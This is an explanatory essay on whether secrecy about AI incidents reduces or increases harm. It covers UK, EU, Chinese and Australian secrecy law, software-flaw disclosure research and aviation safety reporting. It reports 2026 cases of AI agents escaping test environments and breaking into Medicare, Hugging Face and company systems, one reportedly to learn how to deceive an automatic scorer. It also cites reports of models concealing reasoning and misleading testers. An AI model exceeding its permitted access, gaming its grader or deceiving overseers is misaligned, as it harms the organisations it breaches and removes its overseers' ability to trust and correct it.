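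Chamberlain lifted the super-injunction on 15 July 2025, as he explained in the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025). A narrower order replaced it, protecting the contents of the dataset but not the fact of the leak. The court also released four earlier judgments, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (2025).

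While the leak was secret, ministers created a separate scheme to bring affected Afghans to Britain. The government later put its cost at about £850 million, while the Society of Editors spoke of billions. Parliament as a whole did not know about the scheme or the reason for it. Ministers had told a few senior figures, including the opposition's defence spokesman, but not the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may see secret material. The injunction could not have stopped an MP from raising the leak in the House of Commons, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 protects speech there, but MPs who had never heard of the leak could not raise it. Chamberlain described the result as a "scrutiny vacuum".

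Many of the Afghans whose names had leaked did not know about the leak, so they could not decide whether to move house or go into hiding. This is a serious objection to keeping a leak secret from its victims, even when the danger that worries the government is real.

A ministry could seek a similar injunction in the test case without an AI statute, so the British government depends less on Parliament here than an American agency does on Congress. But it would have a harder task than in the Afghan case, where the leaked dataset was the ministry's own and the ministry could name a group that might kill the people in it. In the test case, the developer would be describing its own accident. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge should not stop a publication before trial unless the applicant is likely to show that it should not be allowed. The ministry might meet that test if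 the model had broken into a hospital whose equipment was still vulnerable.

### Free speech under the European Convention

Britain and all 27 EU states belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that is separate from EU law. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including that of companies, but lets a state restrict it if the restriction passes three tests:

- The law must provide for it clearly enough for people to foresee its effect.
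- It must pursue an aim that Article 10 lists, such as national security, preventing crime or protecting confidential information.
- It must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need and goes no further than that need requires.

An order to an AI developer would probably pass the second test easily, and the main dispute would be over necessity. Unlike American courts, the European Court of Human Rights does not presume that a prior restraint is unlawful, and it often gives governments some latitude on national security.

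The court explained its approach in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the Spycatcher case. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the security service MI5, had written a memoir alleging that the service had broken the law. In 1986 the British government obtained injunctions to stop two newspapers from publishing his allegations. An American publisher released the book in July 1987, and travellers could bring copies into Britain. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, nonetheless kept the injunctions in place until October 1988.

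The European judges held by 14 votes to 10 that Britain could justify the injunctions before the American publication, when the government still had a secret to protect, but unanimously that it could not afterwards. They wrote that prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny", particularly when they apply to the press, because news is "a perishable commodity" and even a short delay can take away its value.

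The developer in the test case could use this ruling once the software's maker had published a fix or the victim had announced the break-in. Before then, a government could reasonably argue for a short delay in publishing details of the flaw. A judgment from Strasbourg would come too late to help with a current danger, so a developer would need a quick decision from a national court. The Spycatcher ruling came more than three years after the British courts had lifted the injunctions.

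An employee who breaks confidence may also have a defence under Article 10. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European court ruled 12–5 that the conviction violated his rights. It considered whether he had another way to raise the matter, whether the documents were genuine and whether he acted in good faith, as well as the public interest in the information, the harm he caused and the severity of the punishment. The judges accepted that he had harmed PwC and its clients but gave greater weight to the public interest in the tax debate, even though the documents did not reveal illegal conduct.

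An engineer who told a journalist that her employer had hidden a model's escape could therefore argue that the public needed to know, even if the employer had broken no law. If she had also defied a government secrecy order, a court would have to weigh national security against that argument, which was not an issue in Halet's case. EU whistleblowing law also gives her some protection, including for going public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, but it does not override national rules on classified information.

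### Reporting and confidentiality under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act considers a "systemic risk". Their developers must report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The company that supplies one must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect later than those for general-purpose models.

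Of the two provisions, only Article 55 could cover the test case. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. Developers that signed a voluntary 2025 code of practice face a stricter standard and are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. It is debatable whether these duties apply to a model that the developer has only tested internally.

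Neither article requires the developer to tell the public, and Article 78 makes regulators keep much of what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, investigations, public and national security interests, and classified information. The duty applies to the Commission, national regulators, the bodies that certify AI systems, and "any other natural or legal person" involved in applying the Act.

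Even with those last words, Article 78 is better read as binding only the authorities and anyone who receives the information through them, though no known court decision settles this. A government could argue that the words include the developer, since a developer applies the Act when it files a report. This argument has the same weakness as the one over section 705(d) of the US Defense Production Act, because Article 78 protects information that people obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities" and the developer already had its findings. Article 55 also applies Article 78 to information "obtained" under it, which fits the regulator much better than the developer.

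The AI Act also leaves national security to the member states, so a secrecy order would have to come from national law. Germany's criminal code is broad because it defines a state secret by the danger of disclosure and does not require an official marking. A person can face up to five years in prison for publishing a state secret if an official body kept it secret, or had someone else keep it secret, and publication creates a danger of serious harm to the country's external security. A private laboratory's finding could meet the definition of a state secret in an extreme case, but an ordinary account of a model's escape would be very unlikely to meet it.

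An American secrecy order would not excuse a developer from Article 55. Unless the American agency allowed a confidential report to the AI Office, the developer would have to break one law or the other, and the European Commission could fine it for not reporting.

### China's rules on software flaws

China regulates the publication of software flaws directly. Three government bodies issued the *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. The maker of a network product must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Others who find a flaw may tell the maker, and the rules encourage, but do not generally require, them to tell the government.

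The restrictions on publication apply to everyone in China who finds or collects information about flaws:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker has offered a fix, unless the maker and two ministries have assessed the need to do so.
- They may not publish details of flaws in systems that a network operator is using.
- They may not publish tools made specifically to exploit a flaw.
- They may not give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the product.

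During major national events, publication also requires the Ministry of Public Security's consent. The first restriction has an obvious end point, the release of a fix, but the ban on exploit tools has none.

If the test case happened in China, these rules would cover the technical flaw almost completely. The developer could warn the software's maker, even if the maker was American, but could not send the same details to a foreign laboratory running the same software. The 2021 rules do not expressly forbid the developer to announce that its model had escaped, or to describe the model's behaviour without revealing the flaw. Security researchers elsewhere also normally keep exploit details secret until a fix exists. But Chinese law makes the delay compulsory, and the state receives the maker's report while the flaw may still be unfixed.

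The authorities showed in 2021 that they expected companies to tell them early. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and reported it to the American non-profit foundation that maintains the program, as international practice recommends. The ministry then suspended its security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed it as well.

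Officials can hide much more under the state secrets law, which China revised in 2024. It covers matters of national security and national interest in fields that include science, technology and the economy. Officials choose one of three levels of secrecy, which normally last up to 10, 20 or 30 years, and they can extend the period. If a criminal case depends on whether something is a state secret, the secrecy authorities assess that, and judges rarely question their assessment. The Chinese constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but courts do not strike down laws for violating it.

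In China, it can be hard to know what counts as a state secret. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping his employer buy a commercial database about Chinese oil wells. Officials had reportedly classified the database only after he arranged the sale. Chinese criminal law also punishes people who give foreigners "intelligence", which the courts define to include unclassified, unpublished matters affecting national security. A Chinese developer therefore could not be sure in advance that telling foreign laboratories about its model's behaviour was legal, and might stay silent even without an order.

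### Australia's assistance and access law

Australia's Parliament passed the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act in December 2018. It lets police and intelligence agencies seek technical help from almost any company that offers an online service to people in Australia, which would include the main AI developers. Agencies can make a technical assistance request, which the company may refuse, or issue a technical assistance notice, which the company must obey if it is already able to help. The Attorney-General can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build a new ability.

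In Australia, anyone at a company who reveals a government request or notice can go to prison for up to five years. The offence covers even voluntary requests, so a company that declines one still cannot tell the public about it. In the United States, an informal request carries no such penalty. The Australian law lets the company consult a lawyer, publish the total number of requests and notices it received over a period of at least six months, and ask for permission to say more. A notice can normally last no more than a year, but the law sets no end date for the secrecy.

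Review is weaker in Australia than in Britain, because no judge has to approve a notice before the government issues it. A company can ask a retired judge and a technical expert to assess a capability notice, and independent watchdogs inspect how agencies use these powers. Parliament excluded the notices from the usual law on judicial review, though a company can still argue in court that a notice is unlawful. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech. The High Court recognises only an implied freedom to communicate about politics and government, which might well cover criticism of official secrecy.

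In the test case, the secrecy would cover an agency's request for help and the information connected with it, but not what the developer had already found in its own logs. An agency might try to include silence in the help it demanded. The Act lets agencies ask a company to conceal their covert operations, but a model's accidental escape is not such an operation, and the concealment may not include false or misleading statements. Under the Act, a request or notice also must not prevent a company from repairing a systemic weakness. Any AI secrecy law could usefully include this limit, so that users are not left exposed just to let an intelligence agency keep exploiting a flaw.

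### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In the aftermath, officials at one point considered asking OpenAI to stay silent, though no secrecy order is publicly known to have been involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. It reports that the agent had been told to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing past training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that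 the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

Services Australia did not notice the email until the next afternoon. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September the minister's staff read that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents in other countries and planned to publish more within 6 or 12 business days. They asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied by text message that he would "seek agreement" that OpenAI publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement".

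The message describes a planned request, not an order or a completed agreement. McDonald had some reason to want coordination, as his staff were still checking the logs to confirm what the model had done. But the portal had been offline for three days, so a general announcement would have posed much less danger than a week earlier. A promise of "mutual agreement" would also have let the agency block an announcement indefinitely. An American court would ask whether such a request carried a threat, and the reported message contains none.

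The Australian government made the breach public itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in late September and said he had raised his "extreme concern" with Sam Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI then apologised publicly.

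Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had waited to understand the facts first, and had learned to notify people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

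Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had since notified the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He supported a mandatory disclosure law, which the Australian government was considering. Such a law would have required OpenAI to tell the government about the Medicare breach sooner. Unless the law also set a deadline for informing the public, an official could still ask a company to delay public disclosure, and the company would have no deadline to cite in response.

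## Does secrecy about AI incidents reduce harm or increase it?

Secrecy probably reduces harm when it hides the details of a flaw that attackers can still use, but probably increases it when it hides an incident from people who could prevent the next one. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of software flaws and from aviation. The evidence about AI is thin and comes mainly from the summer of 2026, when several developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

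### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy worry first about attackers, who could copy the method in a report before everyone running the same software has repaired it.

A report can also help rivals even if its technical details are removed. Laboratories spend heavily on approaches that may fail, and if they learned that a competitor's model can find unknown flaws by itself, they would know that the goal is achievable. Gross's study of wartime patents suggests that secrecy orders can keep new ideas out of circulation for years. Semafor argued in a column on the White House's unpublished review framework that early access to models could give the government a head start in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

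Investigators may want an incident kept secret so that a suspect does not destroy evidence. When Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack on its servers, it did not know who was responsible. The police could reasonably have asked it to delay the announcement.

Confidentiality can also make people more candid. An engineer who expects her incident report to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has a reason to leave things out. Early public reports may also be wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted and which outside parties were involved. Dubach does not count these corrections as a failure of public reporting, because the company dated them and explained what had changed.

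### The case against secrecy

Developers build similar models and sometimes hire the same testing companies, so a mistake at one may well exist at another. A 1974 plane crash shows what can happen when a warning stays inside one company. In October of that year, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

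Victims also need to know about an incident so that they can change passwords and find out what an intruder took. Hugging Face advised users in its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. The Afghans whose names leaked in Britain had no chance to protect themselves while the injunction hid the leak.

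Officials may use secrecy to hide their own errors. An agency that tested a model and missed a dangerous behaviour would have a reason to keep a later incident quiet.

Secrecy would also leave voters and legislators to decide on AI policy without the relevant facts. In August 2026 Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Meta a letter that cited the summer's incidents as grounds for federal testing standards and disclosure duties. The senator could hardly have cited those incidents if nobody had disclosed them. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar point about keeping the rules secret. The group's president compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

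Silence can itself alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### What studies of software flaws have found

People who find a flaw in someone else's software have long argued about whether to tell everyone or only the maker. Publishing the flaw may push the maker to release a patch, but it may also help attackers. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

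*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. It estimated that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which may mean a trusted intermediary also speeds up repairs.

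The raw data are less clear. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. But a simple comparison of public and private reports could mislead, because people may report the most serious flaws privately and makers may fix those first anyway. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that makers patched severe flaws faster.

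The evidence on attackers favours some secrecy. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares security flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target systems, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported. But it did not change the total volume of attacks, according to a summary by Temple University. Attackers started earlier, and the flaw was useful to them for a shorter time.

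A patch can also alert attackers to a flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks rose sharply after a software maker patched a previously unpublished flaw, then gradually declined. A secrecy order that ended on the day of the patch would therefore end when the risk of attack was high.

Working exploit code is the most dangerous thing to publish early. The security company Kenna and the research firm Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that criminals gained a critical head start when someone released exploit code before a patch, and that the early release did not make companies using the software protect themselves faster. Kenna had a commercial interest in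 the subject because it sold products for managing such flaws. The result is compatible with the finding that publicity hurries software makers, because makers write patches and their customers install them.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 supports both sides of the debate over secrecy. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit. In May, attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. The NSA's secrecy had left Windows users exposed for years, but publishing the exploit also led to widespread harm because many users still had not installed the patch two months after its release.

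Many security researchers now keep a software flaw secret at first but give the maker a deadline to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the patch. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. This keeps pressure on the maker without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw. An open-ended government secrecy order would remove that pressure.

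These studies directly address only one layer of the test case, the technical flaw. Much of the data is also old, and AI models can now find flaws on their own, so attackers may rediscover a secret flaw sooner than they once did.

### Confidential reports and public investigations in aviation

After the crash of Flight 514, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of near misses. Pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

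Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before adding selected reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports. The system lets others learn from mistakes without revealing who reported them, whereas a secrecy order on an AI developer could also hide what went wrong.

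The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates aviation accidents. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a full report later. Congress forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, although it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. Airlines and manufacturers that help with an investigation may not release information from it without the NTSB's permission. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to such information after a Boeing executive discussed the investigation of a lost door panel with reporters.

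An agency could cite the Boeing episode to defend a temporary gag on an AI developer. But an NTSB investigation begins with a publicly known accident and leads to a public report, and the test case would involve neither.

Flying in the United States became much safer under these arrangements. A joint group of government and industry experts estimated that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The country then went almost 16 years without a major passenger airline crash. Better engines, warning equipment and pilot training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reporting system.

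Incident reports save lives only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB later found records of 85 earlier very close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes there in just over three years.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them to, and OpenAI limited their work to the events of one week. РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their report and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed.

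### The disclosures that followed the Hugging Face attack

Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives most of the dates for the attack and OpenAI's response. The later dates come from Anthropic's account and press reports on Meta and Google.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents carry out the attack; Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
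| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 27 or 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account (sources differ on the date) |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models |
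| 5 August | Meta says that one of its models hacked another company |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 18 September | Google confirms that its Gemini model broke into three companies in May |

Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement prompted it to begin a review on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

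Nobody has shown a similar link for Meta. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to 5 August, and *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta and Anthropic had both used the testing company Irregular, which told NPR (2026) that the incidents were of the same nature. Meta may have learned of its problem from Irregular, from its own review or in some other way.

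Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July, after the news about OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. But Anthropic had privately notified Irregular on 27 July, and that warning alone could have led Irregular to check its work for other clients.

Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but decided not to tell the public. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that Google thought the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. Google also said the model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal published the story.

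Google's silence probably did the victims little harm, because they had received a private warning. It did little harm to other developers too, but only because Anthropic had already described a similar problem in public. If every developer had followed Google's policy, each would have had to find the problem alone or hear about it from a contractor.

### What an early gag would have prevented

If an agency had silenced Hugging Face on 13 July, Hugging Face's users would not have received the advice to replace their access tokens, and OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. A gag order that covered conversations with customers could have prevented that exchange.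 However, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 19 July, so the company might have discovered its role anyway.

The gag order would also have protected little. Hugging Face had already fixed the flaw that let the agents in and removed them from its systems. There was also no criminal for disclosure to alert, though officials could not have known that on 13 July.

If an agency had silenced OpenAI on 20 July, Anthropic would probably have started its review later, and the two organisations would have learned of the break-ins later. The only direct evidence for this is Anthropic's account of its own motives, but it is fairly good evidence because the company began the review two days after OpenAI's announcement.

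A narrow order against publishing exploit code would have changed little. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had privately reported the previously unknown flaw in its test environment to the software's maker. It did not name the product until a week later. Its August report contained no code either. Nobody has publicly reported an attack based on these announcements, although one could have gone unnoticed.

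A longer gag would also have hidden a mistake about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring system worked so that they could deceive it. A safety researcher would treat that as a different and more worrying problem. The two organisations could have discovered this under a confidentiality agreement, but other developers would not have heard about it.

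The disclosures also revealed human errors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff decided not to stop the evaluation. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. This oversight is useful, but it also supports the argument about candour, since another developer might publish less after seeing OpenAI's legal troubles.

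### Developing advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues more broadly against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to hide it for months while using it to speed up its own research. He guesses that developers already take three to nine months to announce a new frontier capability.

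During those months, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably get it wrong, because some faulty systems would try to hide their faults. Even if the system worked as intended, it would give that small group unprecedented power. An employee who spoke out would face officials who already knew the secret and might regard her as a traitor.

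Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by provoking rivals to race harder. He changed his mind because he now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects China's government to find out through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He proposes that developers publish the best scores their internal models have achieved, explain publicly why they believe those models are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He does not want developers to publish the models' weights. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner under his proposal and admits that he is not confident in his conclusions.

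The effect of secrecy depends largely on what rivals already know. American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the atomic bomb project, so one company's published score could still encourage another to speed up. His argument also concerns months of hidden development, so it is a weak objection to a two-week delay in publishing a software flaw.

The argument is much stronger against an order that hides dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relayed an Axios report that some internal models had concealed their reasoning or misled the people testing them. Axios cited more than two dozen sources. Outsiders cannot check such claims without access to the models or the test results, which is the situation Kokotajlo warns about.

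### Confidential early warning

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that developers report dangerous capabilities first to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to the agencies and companies best able to prepare a defence. If a model could break into a widely used program, for example, the program's maker could start on a patch before criminals had a similar model. The finding that software makers patched faster when CERT/CC handled a flaw gives this proposal some support.

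Developers can also warn each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. A small developer outside the group might not hear those warnings.

The main risk is that the government fails to act on a warning, or keeps the flaw secret for its own use, as the NSA reportedly did before WannaCry. A deadline for telling the people at risk would reduce this risk. So would having warnings go to a body that neither attacks foreign networks nor punishes developers, much as NASA collects reports from pilots. With either safeguard, the developer should remain free to publish a general account.

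### What to hide in the test case

The evidence supports treating each layer of the test case differently. The table shows only which choice is likely to reduce harm, and a law might allow more or less secrecy than that.

| Layer | Evidence for hiding it | Evidence for disclosing it | Better policy on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident | First accounts may contain errors, and news may alert a suspect | Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's announcement; TWA's pilots never received United's warning | Disclose within days |
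| The model's conduct | Exact prompts could help others repeat the attack, and news of a capability may encourage rivals | Outside researchers corrected OpenAI's account of its agents' motives | Publish a general account, but withhold working prompts |
| Those affected | Publicity could attract further attacks | Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing | Tell victims at once, but let their names stay private |
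| The technical flaw | Full disclosure brings attacks forward, and the WannaCry exploit worked long after the patch | Makers may patch faster when a flaw becomes public | Tell the maker at once, and withhold details until users have had time to install the patch |
| The order | Its existence could reveal an investigation | Outsiders cannot detect misuse of a power they do not know about | Disclose it unless that would warn a suspect |

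The evidence on secrecy is strongest for technical flaws, where researchers have counted patches and attacks, and weakest for government secrecy orders, because nobody can measure the effects of orders that remain secret. A government could make its orders easier to study by publishing how many it issued each year, how long they lasted and how often a judge ended one early.
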